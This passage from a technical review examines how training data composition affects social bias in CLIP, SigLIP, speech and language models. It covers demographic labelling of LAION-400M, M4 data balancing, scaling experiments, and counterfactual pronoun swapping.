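Curated data did better on a different measure. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 released models on recognising blond hair in photos of celebrities, and reported accuracy for the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy, usually blond men. Models trained on the larger DFN dataset had the highest average, 86.2%. This doesn't contradict the regression, because a model can recognise blond men accurately and still place one race closer to pleasantness than another. Worst-group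 accuracy can also rise without the gap narrowing, if the model improves for every group.

Sarridis and colleagues also show that a simple correlation across released models can be misleading. Larger models had better worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of 0.48. But in 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network differed, the larger model did worse in 16, and worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.56 points. The positive correlation probably arises because larger models are often trained on larger or better datasets. In comparisons where only the dataset differed, models trained on larger datasets and on curated ones still tended to do better.

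### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Researchers can count how often a group appears with a particular word instead of comparing whole datasets. An early attempt, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), looked for occupational stereotypes in part of LAION-400M, inferring gender from pronouns in the captions. Many captions contain no pronoun, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in the images.

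The researchers downloaded 90.7% of the dataset's roughly 400 million pairs before the links disappeared. An object detector drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. After removing boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, in which gender is hard to recognise, the researchers had 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

Three language models that accept images then labelled 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers trained a faster classifier for the whole dataset on 100,000 boxes where all three models agreed, though two matching labels were enough for some "mixed" boxes. The classifier matched the agreed labels on 97.2% of held-out boxes. This probably overstates its accuracy on LAION as a whole, because three models are more likely to agree on easy images. On two outside datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%.

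For race, they searched captions for countries and related terms, then trained another classifier on images that the three models labelled the same way. Two people checked 648 images. Their agreement with the classifier, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.638. Their agreement with each other was only 0.654, so the categories themselves cause much of the disagreement.

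About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people accounted for 28%, about four times as many as Black people, and more than half of the boxes had no clear racial label. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset overall, the share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher.

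### Predicting a model's associations from the counts

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether these counts predict gender associations in models. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they selected captions that contained the word and whose images showed only men or only women. They used the share showing women as the word's gender skew in the data. They then measured whether the word's CLIP embedding was closer to images of women or of men, and fitted a straight line to predict this from the skew.

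The fit is measured by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (m_c-\hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c-\bar m)^2},$$

where $m_c$ is the model's lean for word $c$, $\hat m_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar m$ is the average lean. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the line predicts every word perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than the average.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.71 with test images from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 with test images from two other sources. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63, based on the share of women among 100 generated images per word. Stable Diffusion provides a looser test because its training images came from the larger LAION-5B and its text embeddings come from a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on private data.

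The paper summarises this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias, but $R^2$ measures how much of the variation between words the training data explains, not the total amount of bias. Suppose four occupations have 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% women in the data, and a model's images of them show 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% women. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, even though the model has shifted every occupation 20 points towards men. The real models seem to do something similar. Words with an even split in the data tended to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for many words that appeared mostly with women.

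The linear fit leaves 29% to 43% of the variation in CLIP unexplained, and 36% to 37% in Stable Diffusion. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. The remaining variation may come from proxies, the training process or errors in either measurement.

This is good evidence that the direct pairing of words with men and women accounts for much of the pattern, since a CLIP model trained from scratch learns about sailors only from its training data. It doesn't show how far the association would fall if the words were paired equally often with men and women, because proxies for gender would remain. The result also doesn't extend to race, because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Even for gender, the fit was weak for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. Nearly all the crime words leaned male in both the data and the model, which left little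 variation for a fitted line to explain.

### How labelling errors affect the result

Random labelling errors shrink measured gaps, but they don't necessarily change $R^2$. If the classifier mislabels 5% of men and 5% of women for every word, a true share of women $p$ is measured as $0.05 + 0.9p$, and a straight line fits the measured shares exactly as well as the true ones.

Errors that depend on the word can change $R^2$ in either direction. In the human checks, the classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, which could exaggerate the male skew of words such as "firefighter". The classifier is a fine-tuned model related to CLIP, trained on web images, and may share CLIP's stereotypes. The counts and the model would then agree partly because the same stereotype affected both, and $R^2$ would be too high. Human labels on the images for a few hundred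 words would show how much this affects $R^2$.

The choice of classifier can change even simple demographic counts. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two popular face classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from the larger LAION dataset. One labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, and the other labelled more than 70% male. Sampling error was only about half a percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The classifiers also disagreed about whether Black women were underrepresented. A developer who balanced the data using one classifier could find it clearly unbalanced when measured with the other.

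### Do group gaps survive adaptation?

Developers often connect CLIP to a language model so that the combined system can describe images and answer questions about them. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether a CLIP model's biases predict those of the combined system. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model through a small network and trained only that network, using the same data each time.

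Across 28 comparisons of bias before and after adaptation, using different measures, tasks and attributes, the strongest rank correlation was 0.61 ($p = 0.06$), and most were weak. The direction of a gap also didn't reliably stay the same after adaptation. Some CLIP models matched captions to images of lighter-skinned people more accurately, but the systems built on them didn't consistently answer questions about those people more accurately.

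Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and if the true correlation were 0.5, a study would find a significant result only about 30% of the time. The measures used before and after adaptation also differed, and *Bias after Prompting* argues that such differences can hide a link in language models. The safer conclusion is that these bias scores poorly predict gaps in an adapted system, which leaves open whether pretraining affects those gaps.

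Ramos and colleagues suggest that adaptation makes the models converge because they all have to fit the same language model. To test this, they measured the similarity of every pair of images within each model, then compared these patterns between models. The average similarity between the patterns rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after. This is weak evidence that group differences disappeared, because this kind of similarity score, like CKA, can be close to 1 even when those differences remain.

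They also found that how CLIP models rank on bias depends on the test images. They sorted photos into clusters, such as sports scenes and pictures with guitars, and compared 29 models on each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar photos. Across the models, gender bias on sports photos was almost uncorrelated with gender bias on the full set (−0.01). Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so part of the variation in rankings is noise. Still, a dataset that seems to produce the least biased models on one set of photos may not do so on another.

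## Training experiments with image, image-text and speech models

Controlled training experiments avoid many of the confounds in comparisons of released models. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment on image models, in which balancing the data left most of the gender information in the models' outputs.

### Leakage from balanced data

Wang and colleagues trained some networks to name the objects in photographs from COCO, a collection labelled with 80 kinds of object, and others to name the activity, such as cooking, in photographs from imSitu. In the main comparison, the networks did not have to predict gender. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, the "attacker", to guess from a network's output scores whether the picture showed a man or a woman. The attacker's accuracy is the model's leakage, $\lambda_M$, and random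 guessing would give 50%.

Even a perfect model would leak some information about gender. In COCO, plates appear more often with women, so the correct label "plate" is already a clue. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another attacker on the correct labels, after randomly changing enough of them to make them as inaccurate as the model's answers. This attacker's accuracy, $\lambda_D$, estimates what a model with purely random errors would leak. They call the difference bias amplification:

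$$\Delta = \lambda_M - \lambda_D.$$

To balance the data, they removed images until every object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| Training data | Images of men / women | Leakage from the model | Leakage from equally accurate labels | Amplification, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
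| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing reduced the models' leakage by about 7 points in COCO and 2 in imSitu. But the labels' leakage fell slightly more, so amplification didn't shrink.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from unlabelled proxies, such as children in cooking scenes. Another of their tests supports this. Blacking out the whole box around each person in COCO lowered leakage only from 70.5% to 64.0%, so a person's surroundings reveal a good deal about gender.

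The experiment provides weaker evidence about pretraining. The networks were already pretrained on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues balanced only the data for the later training. The balanced COCO set was also only 27% as large as the original, and they had no unbalanced set of that size for comparison. In addition, one attacker received the model's exact scores, while the other received only a yes or no for each label. Exact scores carry more information, so this difference alone could account for part of $\Delta$.

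Changing the training method reduced leakage more than balancing did. Wang and colleagues trained the COCO network against a second network that predicted gender from the first network's last convolutional layer, which detects visual patterns. This lowered leakage to 64.9% on the original data, with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 54.9% on the balanced data. Balancing may therefore still help when combined with other methods.

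### How M4 selects training examples

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced the pretraining data. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image-text pairs from the web, and used an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) to decide which pairs to keep.

M4 gives each pair a weight $q$, here the probability of keeping it, to bring each group's share close to its target overall and for each label. It looks for the weights that minimise

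$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,(q-\eta)^2\big] + V \times (\text{total violation of the targets}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the average share of pairs to keep, so the first part discourages weights far from $\eta$. The number $u$ strengthens this effect for some pairs, such as high-quality ones. $V$ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises violations beyond a small tolerance.

M4 solves this by going through the data one pair at a time. It keeps two running penalties for each target, one for exceeding it and one for falling short. Together these form a list $v$, which starts at zero. Another number, $\mu$, keeps the average weight at $\eta$. For each pair, the algorithm takes four steps:

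1. It computes a list $a$ of how far this pair pushes the data past each target, in each direction. For a group's overall share, the two entries are $s_k-\pi_k$ and $-(s_k-\pi_k)$, minus the tolerance. For the group's share of a label, the algorithm first multiplies $s_k-\pi_k$ by $y_r$, which is 1 if the pair has the label and 0 otherwise.
2. It sets the weight to $q = \eta - (v \cdot a + \mu)/u$, replacing negative values with 0 and values above a chosen maximum with that maximum.
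3. It adds $\tau\,(q/\eta)\,a$ to the penalties, where $\tau$ is a small step size, and keeps each penalty between 0 and $V$.
4. It adds $\tau\,(q/\eta - 1)$ to $\mu$.

Suppose 60% of a dataset's images show men and 40% show women, and the developer wants half of each. The only target is the share of women. Let $\eta = 0.8$, $u = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$, the maximum weight be 1 and the tolerance be zero. The first image shows a man and gets a weight of 0.8. Its $s-\pi$ is $0-0.5 = -0.5$, so the penalty for having too few women rises to 0.05. If the second image also showed a man, it would get a weight of $0.8 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.775$, while an image of a woman would get 0.825. Because images of men are more common, the gap grows until the algorithm keeps nearly all the images of women and about two thirds of the images of men. Each sex then contributes 40% of the original number of images.

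The same steps also apply to occupations when labels are added. If too few of the images labelled "pilot" show women, images of male pilots get less weight and images of female pilots get more.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee equal predictions, even in a much simpler setting than CLIP. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested M4 on the Adult dataset, where a small network predicts from personal records whether someone has a high income. Balancing cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 18.6 percentage points to 9.1. Methods that changed the training objective or adjusted the predictions afterwards cut it to about 1 point.

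### Balanced data first or last

For CLIP, the researchers prepared two altered versions of the training data alongside the original. The first had equal shares of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. The second also had no correlation between gender and the 42 proxies, such as "briefcase" and "tools".

They split training into two stages to find out how quickly models learn and unlearn each kind of bias. Some models trained on either the original or the balanced data throughout, while others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training. They ran each set-up with three random seeds. The models had about 30 million or 100 million weights for images and the same number for text.

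One test measured a model's general lean towards one gender using 8,000 random ImageNet photos, few of which show people. For each photo, it compared the model's probabilities for the labels "man" and "woman". With no evidence for either label, the two probabilities should be equal on average.

The association test used photos of people from FairFace and UTKFace, which contain faces, and MIAP, which contains scenes that are more ordinary. For each photo, the model chose between an occupation's name and an empty text. The score is the absolute difference between men and women in the average probability of the occupation, averaged over occupations.

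Balancing the data reduced both scores. The general lean followed whichever data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association changed gradually with the total time a model spent on balanced data, whether that time came first or last.

A possible explanation is that a general preference for "man" is a single overall bias, which a few updates can correct or restore. Links between gender and occupations involve many words and scenes, so a model may need many more examples to change them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

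A short round of fine-tuning on balanced images can fix the general lean but leave most of the occupational stereotypes in place. Later training on skewed images could also bring the lean back. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend training on balanced data from the start.

Balancing proxies reduced the general lean score further, particularly in models with large embeddings trained on many examples, but it made the association score harder to reduce.

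Longer training on the original data didn't help with either problem. The general lean stayed about the same, and occupational associations grew stronger.

### Weaker associations, same recognition of gender

In another comparison, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues discarded pairs whose image and text matched poorly, then trained two SigLIP models, a newer variant of CLIP, on ten billion examples each. One model trained on the filtered data unchanged, and the other on a version that M4 had balanced, including the proxies.

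SigLIP's scores don't work well as probabilities, so this test paired a photo of a man with a photo of a woman. The model chose which person had a given occupation, such as nurse. The gap is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points.

| Test photos | Original data | Balanced data | Relative reduction |
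|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 means the model chose one gender in about 69% of pairs. After balancing, the worst occupation on FairFace still had a split of about 65% to 35%.

All three collections improved, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind. The largest gap is also a noisy measure because it depends on a single occupation, which may differ before and after balancing. The balanced data also included proxies, which had made association harder to reduce in the CLIP experiments. Balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better, or the proxies might matter less in a model trained on more and cleaner data.

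Balancing had made the earlier CLIP models worse at matching images with captions, but this model got better at it. The share of COCO images for which a correct caption was among its top five choices rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

A model's associations could weaken because it has lost the ability to distinguish men from women. To test this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had the CLIP models label each photo in the three collections "man" or "woman". Models trained on original and balanced data had similar error rates, with no statistically significant difference. Balancing therefore weakened the associations but left gender about as strongly encoded as before.

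This is fairly good evidence, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. The researchers ran this test only on the CLIP models, not on the SigLIP pair. The test also separates the photos using only the embeddings of the words "man" and "woman", so a trained probe might find a difference that it misses.

All these scores come from final embeddings, so they don't measure the inner layers. They also compare an image's embedding with a word's, and balancing could have changed either one. The embedding of "nurse" may have changed while those of the photos of men and women did not, as happened with "surgeon" in the invented hiring model. Probing the image network alone, layer by layer, would help show where the change happened.

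### A hundred times more data

M4 changes the mix of the training data, while *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* tests whether a larger dataset alone helps. The researchers trained SigLIP models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion different image-text pairs. To keep the amount of training equal, every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with 1 billion pairs were trained on each one up to 100 times.

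The table gives results for the largest model.

| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "male" to "female" for a random ImageNet photo | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Errors in recognising gender | 5.5% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy at locating a home, after ten examples per place | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Largest gap in object recognition between income groups, points | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
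| Largest gap in object recognition between world regions, points | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

More data hardly changed the preference for "male". In a second test, each model saw photos of men and women and chose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Training on 100 billion examples instead of 10 billion did not weaken the models' associations between gender and occupation either.

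This is because the two smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so all three have nearly the same share of men and nearly the same links between gender and occupation. Adding a hundred times more data repeats those patterns more often. A larger sample does include more examples of rare things, such as household objects that seldom appear online.

The study concludes that more data narrows performance gaps between groups. The evidence is better for regions than for income. The income gap shrank clearly only in the smallest model, from 32.5 to 29.0 points. In all three models, the regional gap was 0.3 to 0.9 points smaller with 100 billion examples than with 1 billion. The study reports one score for each combination of model and dataset, so changes this small could be noise.

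A gap can also shrink while every group does worse. In the smallest model, accuracy dropped in all six regions, but the regional gap fell from 4.7 to 4.4 points because Europe lost more than Africa. In the largest model, by contrast, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.6% for Africa and from 95.2% to 96.3% for Europe.

The third row of the table measures encoding, since classifying photos by location from a few labelled examples works much like a probe. As the data grew, the features became more informative about where a home is. If any encoding of origin counts as a fault, more diverse data made the model worse. But a model that recognises household objects from more countries probably also learns what distinguishes those countries, so the same knowledge may help it both recognise objects and locate homes.

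Changing the mix of languages helped where increasing size alone had less effect. Seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up only 0.8% of the data. When the researchers raised each to 1%, the model became better at matching images with captions in those languages and slightly worse in common ones.

Filtering for quality had the opposite effect. The researchers compared a random sample of 5 billion English image-text pairs with 5 billion English pairs that a CLIP model had selected because the image and text matched well. Training on the selected pairs gave better results on ImageNet and similar tests but worse results on tests of cultural diversity and fairness. Pairs selected by a second filter, which was trained on multilingual data, also gave worse results than the random sample on the diversity and fairness tests.

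### Speech models with more or fewer women

Speech experiments have varied the share of women's speech in the pretraining data more systematically. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pretrained two small speech models, TERA and APC, on 100 hours of audiobooks. TERA learns to reconstruct altered recordings, and APC learns to predict what comes next. Women's speech made up 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the data, and the researchers drew at least three random samples for each share.

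They then trained simple linear models on the last layer's activations for five tasks, and tested them separately on men and women for four of those tasks. The total hours of pretraining data and the data for the later tasks stayed the same, so this is close to a direct test of whether group imbalance in pretraining causes a gap in feature quality.

In some tasks, an imbalance in the pretraining speech did cause a gap between men and women. When most of the speech came from men, results for women dropped quickly in speaker identification with both models, and in speech sound recognition with APC. Too little speech from men had the reverse effect. Emotion recognition hardly depended on the mix.

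Models trained on only one sex usually did worst, but including a small share of the other sex recovered most of the lost performance. Training data with 10% to 20% women's speech closed the gap between men and women. Models trained on such unequal data could match those trained on equal shares, and sometimes did better. This suggests that including a group at all can matter more than giving it an equal share, at least for men and women reading audiobooks. Accents and speech disorders vary in other ways, so the same percentages may not be enough for them. Both models also had only three layers, and larger ones may respond differently.

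Meng and colleagues also measured how similar the activations of different models were. APC models had more similar activations when their training data had similar shares of women, so the gender mix changed what the models computed. TERA models had very similar activations whatever the mix. Neither pattern clearly matched the differences in task performance, so a change in overall similarity doesn't reliably show whether a group is worse off.

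The speed of the speech affected performance more than the sex of the speakers did. Doubling the speed of the pretraining recordings lowered TERA's accuracy at identifying speakers from 46.2% to 32.4% and raised its error rate on speech sounds from 49.6% to 65.4%. Doubling the speed is an extreme change, but milder differences in pace also affected some tasks. Pace could therefore confound the results when a developer adds recordings from a new group of speakers.

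### Error gaps in speech recognition

Other experiments trained speech recognition systems and compared their transcription errors rather than their activations. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin and colleagues (2021) built three training sets that differed only in the share of speech from each gender. The system was fairly robust to these differences, but its performance depended on which individuals were in the training data. With few speakers, changing the gender mix can also bring in people who happen to be easier or harder to understand.

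*Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) raised the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The gap between men and women in word error rate, the usual measure of transcription mistakes, was smallest (0.06%) when the training data contained no women, so it didn't shrink steadily as the data became more balanced. That model wasn't the most accurate for either men or women, so choosing a model by its gap alone would have been a mistake. According to the paper, the best compromise between accuracy and fairness was 60% women, with a gap of 0.09%. The paper also examines text difficulty and pitch distribution as possible reasons why the gender mix explains so little.

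Group disparities in large released systems don't closely follow the mix of training data either. Women are underrepresented in much of the speech data available for training, yet *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) found that two multilingual systems, Whisper and Seamless, recognised women's speech better on average in two of three test collections. The systems' training data differs in too many ways to show what caused this, but the result does make it unsafe to infer from the number of recordings alone which group a model serves worse.

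### Associations in speech embeddings

Speech models can also have the kind of association that earlier tests found for words and images. *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) adapts the word-embedding test to recordings. It averages a recording's activations over time within each layer, then sums the layers to get one embedding per recording. The effect size $d$ measures whether one group's voices are closer than another's to pleasant-sounding speech. Unlike the CLIP scores, this measure includes the inner layers.

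In each of five comparisons, at least 14 of the 16 models tested placed one group closer than the other to pleasant speech. The closer groups were women rather than men, White rather than Black Americans, people without disabilities rather than people with them, young rather than old speakers, and speakers with American rather than foreign accents.

These associations partly predicted how the models behaved after Slaughter and colleagues adapted them to judge how positive a speaker's emotion is. In 66 of 96 comparisons, the group with the more pleasant association also received more positive ratings, whereas about 48 would be expected by chance. However, the 96 comparisons reuse six sets of recordings across 16 related models, so they provide much less evidence than 96 independent tests would.

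*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to ten models trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. The effect size for gender still ranged from 0.07 to 1.33. A version of wav2vec 2.0 with 3 wide layers scored 0.07, while a version with 12 narrow layers and almost the same number of weights scored 0.85, so architecture alone can change the score a great deal.

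Model size had no consistent effect. The gender score was 1.21 in the standard version of wav2vec 2.0 and 0.58 in the large version, but the large version associated American accents with pleasantness more strongly. Longer pretraining tended to strengthen associations, as it did in CLIP models trained on unbalanced data.

These audiobook recordings contain similar amounts of speech from men and women, so this balance did not prevent a strong gender association. But the association may come from acoustics rather than a social stereotype. If pleasant speech tends to be higher in pitch, women's voices could resemble it for that reason alone. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on simple acoustic measurements, which involve no training. Most gave gender scores near zero, but one widely used set, which summarises the shape of the sound spectrum, gave 0.50. Many of the trained models scored higher,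 so acoustics as measured this way probably don't explain the whole association.

Lin and colleagues varied the models and kept the data fixed, while Meng and colleagues varied the data but measured performance rather than association. Running the association test on models like theirs would show whether the share of women in the pretraining data changes how a model represents women's voices.

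## Training experiments with language models

Text is easier to edit than photographs or recordings, so researchers can change a group cue in a language model's training data without changing the surrounding text. Counterfactual augmentation pairs each training sentence with a copy that swaps the gendered words, for example adding "He is a nurse" alongside "She is a nurse". In principle this also balances proxies for gender, because every other word in the sentence now appears equally often with "he" and "she". In practice the balance depends on which words are swapped. Early versions didn't swap people's names, so a name like "Katie" could still link gender to the words around it.

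### Swapping gendered words

Sellam and colleagues' pronoun-swapping experiment with BERT weakened gender associations with occupations but didn't remove them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports a much larger effect from continued pretraining on text augmented with swapped sentences, which cut BERT's "he-she" bias score from 1.27 to 0.08. That score compares the probabilities the model gives to words that could fill a blank, and the swapped sentences train the model to equalise almost exactly those probabilities. A low score is therefore weak evidence of reduced bias elsewhere in the model.

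Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, studied the embeddings of BERT and a related model, ALBERT, after counterfactual augmentation and after two methods that edit or constrain embeddings. They trained a probe to separate words with an explicit gender, such as "woman" and "man", then applied it to stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "warrior", in sentences without gendered words. They conclude that the methods hide gender information from the usual bias scores but leave a significant amount of it in the embeddings. The usual scores also conflicted. One embedding method sharply lowered an association score and raised a fill-in-the-blank score, and the other did the reverse.

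A cleaner test of the data came from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the training text, its exact order and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) started from a checkpoint and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and also repeated the last 21% for the 1.4-billion-weight model.

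The change reduced stereotyping on two tests at every model size. In one of them, WinoBias, models choose which pronoun fits an occupation. The largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. Each retrained model had the same starting point and data order as the original, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the difference.

But the last stretch of text had almost no masculine pronouns, so the data wasn't balanced, and the models may simply have come to prefer "she". On a test with 20 stereotypically male jobs and 20 stereotypically female ones, a model that always answers "she" would match the stereotype half the time and look neutral. The largest model scored below half, which a blanket preference can't explain, so something more must have happened in it. For the other models, a preference for "she" is hard to distinguish from a real reduction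 in stereotyping. In the CLIP experiments, the general lean towards one gender followed whatever data came last, while occupational associations changed slowly. Biderman and colleagues measured only outputs, so their experiment can't show whether the same happened inside Pythia.

### When a balanced classifier hides an unbalanced model

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) measured both activations and errors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict people's occupations from short online biographies, using either the original data or one of several altered versions.

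Their internal measure, compression, builds on the description-length probe. It divides the number of bits needed to send everyone's gender without the activations by the number needed with them. For 1,000 biographies, half of them of women, sending gender without the activations takes 1,000 bits. If the activations reduce this to 250 bits, compression is 4. Higher values mean gender is easier to read from the activations.

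For errors, they calculated the gap between how often the classifier recognised each occupation for women and for men, and correlated it with the share of women in that occupation. A high correlation means the classifier does relatively better on women in jobs where women are common. They then froze the fine-tuned model, trained a new final layer on the original data and measured the errors again.

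| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Error correlation | After retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by copying the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by deleting the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| First names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data by deletion reduced the measured bias, but most of it returned with a new final layer (third column). The improvement had therefore come largely from the classifier rather than the activations beneath it. As a check, Orgad and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only a classifier on the balanced data. The correlation fell to 0.15, even though the activations could not have changed.

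The two ways of balancing also moved compression in opposite directions. RoBERTa's compression was 10.12 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original data removed much of the gender information, while fine-tuning on copied examples removed far less. Knowing that the data is balanced is therefore not enough to predict how fine-tuning changes the encoding of gender, even when the balancing methods equalise the same counts.

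Compression is also a flawed measure, because part of the score reflects the input text. A RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model, presumably because words such as "she" leave a trace in the activations whether or not the network has learned anything.

Counterfactual augmentation did better in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. It cut compression from 1.98 to 1.50, and the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. After the researchers retrained the final layer, the gap was 3.7 points, against 6.1 for the model without augmentation, so the altered data seems to have made a lasting change to the activations in this task. However, all of these experiments changed only the fine-tuning data, and every model started from the same pretraining.

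### Does pretraining data matter after fine-tuning?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) argue in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that changes made before fine-tuning matter less than the fine-tuning data. They also used RoBERTa and the biographies, with pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the model's word embeddings, subtracted gender directions from them, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights.

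None of this changed the classifier's errors much. Without any pretraining, the pattern of gender gaps across the 28 occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the pattern under normal pretraining. After the researchers subtracted gender directions, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In a regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5%.

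Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the fine-tuning data, which hardly helped a pretrained model. The gaps with and without balancing correlated at 0.94. A correlation can't show whether every gap shrank by the same proportion, but they also describe the gaps as fairly stable in size. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every comment mentioning groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data. This removed the original pattern of bias only if the model had never been pretrained. Pretraining evidently creates associations that remain after simple edits to the fine-tuning data, which weakens the case for looking at that data alone.

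The result on balancing seems to conflict with that of Orgad and colleagues, who reduced the gaps considerably by deleting biographies. A likely reason for the difference is that their biographies still contained pronouns. A classifier trained on balanced data can stop relying on "he" and "she", but when the pronouns are already gone, only proxies such as "mother" remain, and balancing the number of men and women doesn't remove those. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

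Steed and colleagues also never changed the pretraining text, and noise and subtraction are only rough substitutes for training a model on different text. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result for early intervention. The study fine-tuned a model on one task with an objective that penalises bias, then attached a new classifier and fine-tuned the model again on another task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. The study changed the training objective and not the data, so it does not test the effect of the pretraining text.

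### When stereotypes appear in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues tracked stereotypes throughout training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, including some from OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models with public training data. Their main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of paired sentences. For example, one sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the other says the same about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length.

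In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, and then changed little. In a separate run with frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps. Before training, when the model had learned no stereotypes, it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion, so some of each score evidently comes from the wording of the sentences. After 20,000 steps the figure had risen to 41%, a large move towards stereotypes, although it would still count as a bias against them if 50% were neutral.

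To find out where the preferences come from, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of the training text. For a group word $u$ and a descriptive word $v$, they calculated pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)},$$

where $P(u,v)$ reflects how often the two occur within 40 words of each other. If "lazy" appears near a nationality four times as often as chance predicts, its PMI is 2. If "diligent" appears there twice as often, its PMI is 1, and the difference of 1 favours the stereotype. They then correlated these differences with the model's preferences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

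There was no correlation before training. It was positive and significant on both tests from step 2,000 onwards, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it rose as the models got better at predicting text. This fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns other facts about which words go together. Like the counts from LAION-400M, the correlation doesn't show how far a preference would fall if someone edited the text.

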